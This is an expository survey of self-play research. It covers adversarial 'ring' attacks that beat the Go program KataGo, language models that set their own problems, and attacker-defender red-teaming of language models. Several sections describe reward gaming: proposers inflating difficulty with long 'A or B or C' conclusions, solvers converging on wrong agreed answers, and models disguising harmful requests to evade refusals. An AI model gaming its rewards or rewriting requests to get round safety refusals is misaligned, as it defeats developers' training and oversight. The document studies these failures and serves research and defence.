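Go has no dice, so developers add randomness to self-play. AlphaGo Zero mixed noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search and chose its early moves partly by chance. This varies the games, but most still follow lines that the network and the search already rate well.

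### Training an opponent for one frozen program

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, follows the AlphaZero recipe with many changes that reduce the computing needed for training. Volunteers supply that computing and had contributed over 95 million training games by July 2026, when the KataGo training site was still listing new and stronger networks. The site's ratings come from games among a variety of networks, specifically to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. According to the site, the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other.

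In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for the kind of opponent that such ratings leave out. Gleave and others had tried this in 2020 against the simulated bodies that Bansal and colleagues trained by self-play. Their adversaries often won by collapsing into odd poses that made the other body stumble without contact. The simulated bodies moved worse than people do, so more capable systems might not have had this weakness. KataGo was a much harder test because it was far stronger than any human and had trained for a zero-sum game, in which every opponent tries to beat it.

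Wang and colleagues froze one KataGo network, the strongest of its time, and trained an adversary only on games against it. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player. During training, it could query KataGo's network about any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary used the same combination of network and tree search as KataGo, with three changes:

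- **Whose moves it learns from.** The adversary's network trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because its job was to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
- **How it predicts replies.** Ordinary self-play search uses one network for both sides. The adversary's search instead took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, so it looked for moves that worked against this particular opponent.
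- **How it gets started.** To keep the adversary from losing every game at first, Wang and colleagues started it against early checkpoints playing without search, and moved it on to later checkpoints and more search as its win rate rose.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights because they wanted it to explore, and because a copy of KataGo might have become only a slightly better Go player. To show that an adversary had found a specific weakness, they checked that it took much less compute to train than KataGo had and that ordinary players could beat the adversary.

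The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered in the large area that KataGo appeared to control. KataGo passed, the adversary passed, and under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, the scattered stones meant that KataGo scored nothing for that area. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

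Wang and colleagues patched this weakness by hand, with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the procedure against the patched program, the new adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo evaluates positions, which was more than a technicality about scoring.

### The ring

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attack works. The adversary makes a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it, one at a time, until it can capture the whole ring with a single stone. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't use them. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before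 the capture.

KataGo's strength depends on how many search steps (called visits) it takes before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version was much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 steps. The adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary used only 600 steps per move, and training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

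If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 search steps was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. Timbers and colleagues had used a similar attack on a private copy of AlphaZero, and won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 search steps. With 800 steps, AlphaZero was about as good as a top professional, and perhaps better. Wang and colleagues' result therefore shows that the problem persists at levels of play well beyond human ability.

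The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat every time. Suppose an amateur always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo. The equilibrium among these three players then gives the adversary and KataGo a weight of 34% each and the amateur 32%, so the Nash clustering from the previous section would put the amateur and KataGo in the same cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to become rarer near the top of a game like Go. That may be true among people who are trying to play well, but this cycle includes both weak amateurs and a program far stronger than any human.

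People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which is enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since reproduced the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

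The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Its search was still predicting the replies of the program it had trained against. Even these few wins are notable, because the adversary loses to amateurs.

### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Go should be one of the easiest places to fix a weakness like this, because its programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing more robustly doesn't conflict with playing well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

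In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on examples of the ring attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which one was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 network trained this way beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search.

An attacker can keep training too. Tseng and colleagues report that more training against a defended network raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% as much computing as the defence had used. The adversary still attacked rings, with a slight variation. They also trained a different adversary, which won 91% of its games at 512 search steps without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating board positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

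In February 2024 the developer added positions from these newer attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which favoured larger, oblong rings. It beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 search steps.

Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race between a defender and an adversary. In each round, they first trained the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they trained the adversary against the improved defender. The adversaries used 18 times as much computing as the defenders.

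Both sides improved in the second sense of progress, which is beating everything that came before, and did not just cycle through strategies. Given at least 16 search steps, each defender usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and each adversary beat the earlier defenders. The defenders' training data included games from every previous round, which helps to explain why they could still beat old attacks. The adversaries' data did not go back that far, so their newer attacks must also have worked on older defenders.

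But the final defender was still easy to exploit. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 search steps. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary from an early version that did not yet use rings and had never played the intermediate defenders. It rediscovered a ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

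A 42% win rate shows a substantial weakness in the defender, even though the adversary loses most of its games. These games can't end in a draw, so one colour must win if both sides play perfectly. If the adversary wins 42% of its games with each colour, an ideal opponent would win at least 71% overall, because it would win every game with the favoured colour and could copy the adversary with the other. The defender's exploitability would then be at least 0.42.

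The defence helped against the fresh adversary, which won only 4% of its games at 4,096 steps and did not improve with more training. But the ninth-round adversary's 42% win rate shows that the final defender is still unsafe at high levels of search, which the fresh adversary's results alone would not reveal.

KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might cause the weakness, because a ring can stretch across most of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

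A Go program built on a transformer instead of a convolutional network had the same weakness as KataGo. After further training, the adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 search steps. A much deeper transformer might do better, but convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness.

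| Program under attack | Adversary | Program's search steps | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81% |
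| Defender after nine rounds | Fresh | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows don't reliably rank the defences. The December 2023 network also lost fewer games when it searched more, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it lost 27% of games at 65,536 search steps.

### Why self-play leaves the weakness in place

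Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A player that meets only opponents of equal strength that evaluate positions the same way has little reason to explore unusual ones. For example, to attack the ring on purpose, a player must first recognise that it is in danger. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so if the defender wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, the attacker does too. Neither side then tries to capture it, so the games that would correct the mistake rarely happen.

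Self-play seems to remove some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early KataGo checkpoint worked poorly on later ones. The attack on the latest network also worked poorly on the early checkpoint, though it did work on one from about a quarter of the way through training. So weaknesses change during training, and a network can lose one and still have others.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the defenders in the arms race played 18% of their games against ring attackers and still lost to new versions. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer attributes this to the variety of rings. They differ in size, in how many empty points each group has left, in whether the stones inside are alive, and in many other ways, so there are an enormous number of combinations. Ordinary self-play covers similar fights between non-ring groups quite well,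 but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. Each adversary finds one or two of the many gaps and keeps using them, so training against it closes only those.

People generalise much better than the networks do against this attack. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against it and that the variations that defeat the networks make little difference to a human player. Amateurs learn to watch the empty points around groups of any shape. KataGo's network seems to have learned something that works for ordinary groups but not for rings.

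A later experiment suggests that self-play is not the only kind of training that leaves this weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks for full-size Go on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. Both networks played the original adversary from 24 openings in which a ring was already forming. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 23.9% against a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers.

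Strong human players seldom build such rings either, so the convolutional network's result fits the view that the weakness comes from rare examples and poor generalisation, whatever the source of the training games. The mixed design clearly helped, but Ju and colleagues tested it only against an adversary trained on another program. KataGo's patched networks also did well in that test, but they did worse once someone trained a new adversary against them.

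Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster attack methods, so that a defender can train against many more kinds of ring. Alternatively, developers could use the population methods and regularised learning described in earlier sections, in the hope that training finds such attacks by itself. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league are much like Wang and colleagues' adversary. But the nine-round arms race already included a dedicated attacker, and the weakness remained.

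Other ways to look for weaknesses may take less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations a fixed player handles badly, without training an opponent. It keeps a varied collection of these situations, which might suit a problem where each trained adversary finds only one or two.

### How much a specialist's wins matter

One could reply that KataGo is still extraordinarily good at Go. Professionals and amateurs had used it for about three years to practise and analyse games, and Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the ring. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every program must have some weakness. Someone who wants a strong training partner has little reason to care that a specialised opponent can find one.

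According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The head start was worth 18.5 points, and he won by 11.5, mostly by securing territory and avoiding fights. So the best human needed considerable help to win by ordinary means, and people still saw the result as an upset. Pelrine had won with the ring attack while giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. Shin and Pelrine faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions, but the contrast shows that a program's ordinary strength is a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

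The reply is therefore sound for ordinary use but fails when an opponent has a reason to look for weaknesses. Training the attacks took a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, people can learn them from game records, and a program can be vulnerable even if no attacker has had access to it. The attacks also cause mistakes that a beginner could avoid, so the weakness is more serious than falling slightly short of perfect play.

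The defences have increased the amount of computing it takes to train a winning adversary, which is progress by one of the measures that Tseng and colleagues use. It is unclear whether that has continued since 2024. In September 2026 the KataGo project reported that its main training run was going well with new transformer models. The vision transformer's losses give reason to doubt that the new design will remove the weakness, but that network was much smaller and weaker than KataGo's best. The Go tests described here that used freshly trained adversaries all predate the new models, so good results against the old adversaries would not show that the weakness is gone.

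## Language models that set their own problems

A Go program that plays itself never runs out of games to learn from, and the rules determine who won each one. A language model learning mathematics or programming usually depends on people to collect the problems and supply the correct answers, and it earns a reward when its answer matches theirs. Since 2025, several teams have tried to remove this dependence by having the model write the problems too. The model writes a problem in one role, the proposer, and tries to answer it in the other, the solver. Training then adjusts how the model performs both roles.

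### Rewarding problems that are hard but solvable

A solver learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every attempt earns the same reward. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, therefore have the solver try each new problem several times, and they reward the proposer according to the fraction $s$ of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

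If the solver attempts each problem eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once, 0.125 for one solved seven times, and zero for an impossible one. Zhao and colleagues say they aim for moderately difficult problems, but this formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver can barely solve.

In Absolute Zero, one language model plays both roles under different instructions. Every problem concerns a short Python program and takes one of three forms:

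- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them. The solver sees only half of the examples and has to fit the rest as well, so it can't simply list the cases it has seen.

The outside check is to run the code. A new problem enters training only if its program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. The last test is imperfect, since a program that prints the result of a coin flip passes it half the time.

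Zhao and colleagues supplied a single starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, then raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code tasks. The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to this stage of training, since the starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

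R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues also introduced in 2025, has no outside check. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that two copies of a model take turns learning, one as proposer and one as solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when that answer makes up half of the attempts. If five attempts out of ten give 12 and the other five all give different answers, the proposer gets the full reward and 12 counts as correct, even if the true answer is 15. R-Zero can therefore use ordinary mathematics questions without being given the answers, but nothing in the loop can correct the most common answer when it is wrong.

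### A different failure from cycling

In a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, each version beats the one before it, and every win is scored correctly. A proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which attempts them, are not playing a zero-sum game. Absolute Zero's proposer earns more reward when the solver fails more often, but nothing if the solver always fails, so both can do well or badly together.

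Their training can fail in two ways. The proposer may drift towards problems that earn a reward but teach nothing, or the solver may settle on wrong answers that the reward treats as right. Training then doesn't push the system back towards what it did earlier, because its rewards are already high. Adding old opponents wouldn't obviously help, since the problem isn't that another strategy beats the current one. As with the careless marker who favoured long answers, the reward no longer measures how well the models do the task. Developers can detect this only with a test from outside the training loop, such as problems whose answers they already know.

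### Checking the problems or checking the answers

Developers can use an outside check to decide which problems enter training, which answers earn a reward, or both. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these uses in a system modelled on Absolute Zero, where a 4B model had to predict the output of Python programs.

Their filter admits a problem only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, any problem in a readable format is admitted. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's actual output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same problem. They rewarded the proposer for the solver's failures, measured against either the actual output or the answer the proposer had claimed. They ran seven of the eight combinations of these settings, and repeated them in a tiny invented language described below.

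| Filter | Proposer's standard | Solver's standard | Python accuracy | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Actual output | Actual output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Actual output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Actual output | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Actual output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
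| Off | Actual output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

A solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well in Python as one rewarded for correct answers when the filter was on. Without the filter, every version ended with an accuracy below 1%, far worse than before training, including the version that compared every answer with the program's actual output.

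### How agreement replaces truth

The solver gives sixteen answers to each problem, and the agreement reward for an answer is the share of the sixteen that match it. Suppose the true output is 8, but nine of the answers are 7, five are 8 and two are something else. Each wrong 7 earns 9/16, while each correct 8 earns only 5/16. Training makes 7 more common, which raises its reward further. Once all sixteen answers are 7, they all earn 1. The training method learns from how each answer's reward differs from the group average, so it can no longer correct the solver's wrong answer.

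In the unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that its answers almost always matched each other and were almost always wrong.

Rewarding agreement can also push a model towards correct answers. If three of sixteen attempts are right and the other thirteen are wrong in different ways, the right answer earns 3/16 and each wrong one earns 1/16. This is plausible when a problem has one definite answer, because there are many ways to make a mistake. A program that crashes has no correct output, so the highest reward goes to whichever answer happens to be most common. That probably explains why the agreement reward works only once the filter is added. It also fits a finding by He and colleagues, which Pu and colleagues cite, that such rewards work when a model's confidence correlates with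 correctness.

The solvers rewarded for matching the actual output failed for another reason. Some Python programs print the items of a set in an order that changes between runs, or depend on something outside the program. The recorded output is one of several possible outputs, and a solver cannot predict which by reasoning. Without the filter, such programs filled the training pool.

Pu and colleagues used the invented language to separate the two failures. It has fifteen operators, such as addition and "greater than", and works on two whole numbers. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value, so no problem can be ambiguous. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, while solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18. False agreement can therefore spread even when every valid problem has a clear answer, while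 the other collapse occurs only with ambiguous problems.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more than correcting the reward. Their Python results support this, but their results in the invented language show that the reward also matters once ambiguity is gone. The filter also runs every program, so a filtered system with an agreement reward still relies on an outside check, just at an earlier stage. The evidence that the filter improves learning in the invented language is weak. Those scores come from 150 test problems, so chance typically moves them by about four percentage points, and the filtered runs finished only seven to ten points above where they started.

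### A better-informed proposer can make things worse

In the unfiltered Python runs, the agreement-driven solver collapsed in fewer steps with a proposer that knew the true outputs than with one that relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the informed proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could more easily converge. With the filter on, the same pairing reached 0.67.

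The reward formula suggests another possible reason. The informed proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers are false, so training favours problems on which the solver's most common answer is wrong. The agreement reward then makes the solver more likely to give that answer. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the effect may not be general, since in the invented language the solver paired with the informed proposer finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

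Pu and colleagues also tried a leaky filter, which admitted a fixed share of the invalid programs, with the agreement reward and the uninformed proposer. At a leak of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but only 0.004 at 40%. At the 40% leak, a broader average that included other kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

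Another run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. By step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run whose filter stayed strict. Oddly, this did more harm than the same leak from the start, though some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

Strict filtering kept training stable, but learning eventually stopped. It was fast for about 160 steps, then slower until about step 440 while the solver practised on stored problems. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems were entering the pool.

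### Correct proofs of useless theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what limits much longer runs. They used the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so agreement on a wrong answer could not earn a reward. They measured how many problems a 7B model could eventually prove from a fixed target set of 3,323, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

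In each of about 200 rounds, the solver made eight attempts at every target. For each target it had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler theorem, and the solver attempted that too. The proposer received no reward for a theorem that the solver never proved or that was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise its reward was $1 - s$, as in Absolute Zero.

With this reward alone, the quality of the proposer's theorems declined. Over 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving "A or B" only requires proving one of the two, so a long list of alternatives can make an easy theorem look difficult. Suppose a theorem offers eight alternatives, only one of which the solver can prove, and the solver picks one at random. It succeeds an eighth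 of the time, and the proposer receives a reward of 0.875. The solver gets plenty of practice and all its successful proofs are correct, but it learns little that helps it prove the targets.

To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, a copy of the starting model that scored each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for how simply it was stated. They multiplied the proposer's reward by this score. With the guide, the proposer's theorems stayed similar in length and form to the targets throughout. The guide still depended on human judgement, because the team had read the theorems from a long trial run and written instructions to penalise the faults they found.

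Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far and extrapolated it to estimate where each method would level off. The estimated ceiling for their full method was 7% higher than for the best version of plain reinforcement learning. It was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1%, so the guide seems to help a little.

Showing the proposer the unsolved targets appears to have mattered more. When the team removed both the targets and the guide, the proposer still wrote many solvable problems, but the solver did no better than with plain reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer, as DeepMind did for its mathematics system AlphaProof, gave a smaller gain than training it, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem a fixed proposer writes.

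The solver can also cause the proposer to fail. With one common training method, the solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and adding it brought almost no benefit.

After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7B model had proved more targets than a 671B model from the same family did with four attempts per problem. This doesn't show that the smaller model is better at proving theorems, because it had trained on these same problems, its score counted every target it had ever proved, and it generated about 1,900 outputs per target, including those used on the proposer's theorems.

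### Many problems, few ideas

To discourage repetition, R-Zero lowers the reward for questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't check for repetition across batches. It also misses questions that differ in wording but need the same solution, such as one about the legs of chickens and rabbits and another about the wheels of different vehicles.

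A 4B model trained with R-Zero for five iterations improved from an average of 42.6 on mathematics tests to 49.1 after three iterations, then fell back to 42.9. Meanwhile, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be essentially repeats of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. So the proposer did something like cycling through questions, although the decline in the solver's scores is not itself a cycle.

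R-Diverse keeps a record of all past questions and turns each into a short program, so that it can compare solution methods rather than wording. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training. With these changes, the average rose in every iteration and reached 52.6. Without the record of past questions, it reached only 49.6. An 8B model showed a similar pattern, though R-Zero lost much less of its gain there. R-Diverse still takes the solver's most common answer as correct, so a lack of outside checking need not ruin a short run, but five iterations are little evidence about longer runs.

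In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for fifteen rounds and found that accuracy peaked at round 4 and then declined. As an early warning, they propose training a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measuring how much worse it predicts the next round's. The difference fell to zero at round 3, one round before the peak. This measures novelty rather than usefulness, so a proposer that suddenly switched to random text would also score high.

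*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) offers a way to think about the difference between real progress and cycling. It treats all theorems as points in a network and links two theorems if every prover of a given kind would have almost the same chance of proving either, so a prover that has learned one theorem can usually prove its neighbours. The proposer moves at random from known theorems to neighbouring ones, and the prover trains on the theorems the proposer finds.

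They prove that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the network is well enough connected. For the simplest random walk, the condition is that for any finite set of theorems $A$,

$$\kappa \cdot |\partial A| \ge \deg(A)$$

Here $|\partial A|$ is the number of links leading out of the set, $\deg(A)$ is the total number of links at its members (counting a link twice if both ends are inside), and $\kappa$ is a constant that must be the same for every set. If the theorems form a single endless line, a stretch of 100 has only two links leading out and a total of 200. The ratio falls toward zero as the stretch grows, so the condition fails. If the theorems form an endless branching tree with three links at each point, a connected group of $n$ theorems has $n + 2$ links leading out and a total of $3n$. The ratio is always more than a third, so the condition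 holds.

The number of theorems a prover can prove could grow exponentially even if the new ones were all longer and longer sums, so Chen and Li also count the theorems that lie within a few steps of something the prover already knows. Two provers that can each prove six theorems may differ greatly on this count if one knows six close neighbours and the other knows three in each of two separate areas. Chen and Li describe a proposer that spreads out its choices to raise this count. Their guarantee assumes that the proposer can efficiently list a theorem's neighbours, a sort of judgement that Bailey and colleagues had to get from a guide.

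### Playing games instead of writing problems

A model can also avoid the problem of a bad proposer by practising on games with fixed rules. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, reasoning in words before each move. All three games are zero-sum, and the rules determine the winner. This training raised a 4B model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5, although none of the tests involved these games. Training only on Kuhn poker, which uses just three cards, raised the score to 43.4. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7.

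Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits in the games that also help elsewhere, such as working through cases one at a time. Late in training, it did this in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions.

They also argue that self-play kept the model learning. As evidence, they report that its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed at 51–52%, while a model trained against a fixed opponent raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5% and stopped improving on the reasoning tests. The reasoning tests are good evidence for this, but the steady win rate is not, because it can hide a collapse, as it did in *Territory Paint Wars*.

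The training was also fragile. One model played both sides, and the two sides of a game can have unequal chances of winning. When Liu and colleagues did not correct for this, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%, even though every game result was scored correctly.

### Does the model learn anything new?

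A common objection is that reinforcement learning only makes a language model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this by giving the model, before training, many attempts at each problem. A model with a 5% chance of success on one attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 90%, it has mostly learned to choose an answer it would already have given sometimes, though it appears to have gained a new ability.

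*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from formatting answers properly.

SPIRAL's results look partly like this too. Before training, its 4B model did worse at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing moves at random, which suggests it was failing to use what it knew. After training on all three games, it won an average of 59.5% of its matches against a fixed opponent across six games. A version of the model with ordinary instruction training and no practice at these games won 57.6%. Models that had more training before SPIRAL also gained far less on the reasoning tests, between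 1.4 and 2.0 points.

Other results suggest that the objection is too sweeping. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. That chance rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The model first became able to solve more problems, then solved them more reliably. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies that the original model lacked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

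A proposer could help when a model never solves a problem. Without a solution the model earns no reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. The proposer could set easier problems first. A solver that learns to prove a simple version of a theorem may then have some chance of proving the full one.

Bailey and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this here. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 of their targets unproved after 4 million outputs. Their method proved almost 10% of those within 8 million outputs. That is twice as many outputs, but the method had made steady progress on these targets from the beginning. It also proved more targets overall than repeatedly sampling proofs without training. Testing whether the newly proved theorems were truly beyond the original model would require giving it a very large number of attempts at them.

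Even pure sharpening can be valuable when users can't check the model's answers. A correct answer among 1,000 wrong ones is then of little use, so most of the benefit comes from making the model more likely to give the correct one first. Sharpening matters less with Lean, where a user can request 1,000 proofs and keep the one that passes.

### What an outside check guarantees

An outside check can guarantee that a rewarded answer is correct for the problem as written, but even in Lean, the written problem may not be the intended one. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean and removed about a third because another language model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove.

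Training can collapse even when a grader checks the model's answers. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7B model on programming problems written by people and rewarded it only for code that passed a grader. In one run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall. The model did not set its own problems, so bad self-made problems can't explain the fall. Lin thinks that training narrowed the model's answers to a few brittle patterns. With a different training method, the model reached a higher success rate by the end of a series of runs, but within each run the rate still fell about 17 percentage points from its peak.

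Checking only the final output of a model's code does not assess how the model reaches its answers. Zhao and colleagues, who used this kind of check, report that one of their models, based on Llama, occasionally wrote what they call "concerning chains of thought" during training.

Many tasks have no outside check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed work on self-play for language models and found it concentrated in areas where a program can verify the answer. They also trained two mathematics models on a selection of the models' own answers. Both improved for three rounds, then gained little or nothing from further training. For open-ended work such as creative writing or forming scientific hypotheses, a model usually judges the answers instead, and a solver can learn to get higher scores from that judge without getting better at the task.

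## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways round the refusals, such as hiding a request inside a story. Adding each new trick to the next round of training leaves the model still vulnerable to the next one. Several teams have therefore turned red-teaming, the practice of searching for such weaknesses, into self-play. An attacker model learns to write inputs that make a defender model misbehave, while the defender learns to resist them. A program can check for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as revealing a secret number. Deciding whether an answer is harmful usually takes judgement, so another model judges the answer and sets the reward.

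### The game and its rewards

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, which much later work uses as its point of comparison. One network plays both roles under different instructions:

1. The attacker receives a plain request, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the request without changing the intent, so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious.
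3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the main cases are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
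| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers safely | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the same total with the sign reversed, plus separate rewards for keeping the intent and using the right format.

The four meanings of progress need small changes here because attackers and defenders have different roles. A defender makes progress in the first sense if it resists the latest attacker, in the second if it also resists all earlier ones, in the third if the best possible attacker succeeds less often, and in the fourth if it becomes safer in real use while staying helpful.

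### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The proof concerns a simplified game with four premises:

1. The game is zero-sum. The defender's reward $r$ lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker receives $-r$.
2. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, and a safe answer earns at least 0.
3. The defender can always refuse. A refusal counts as safe and earns 0, whatever the prompt.
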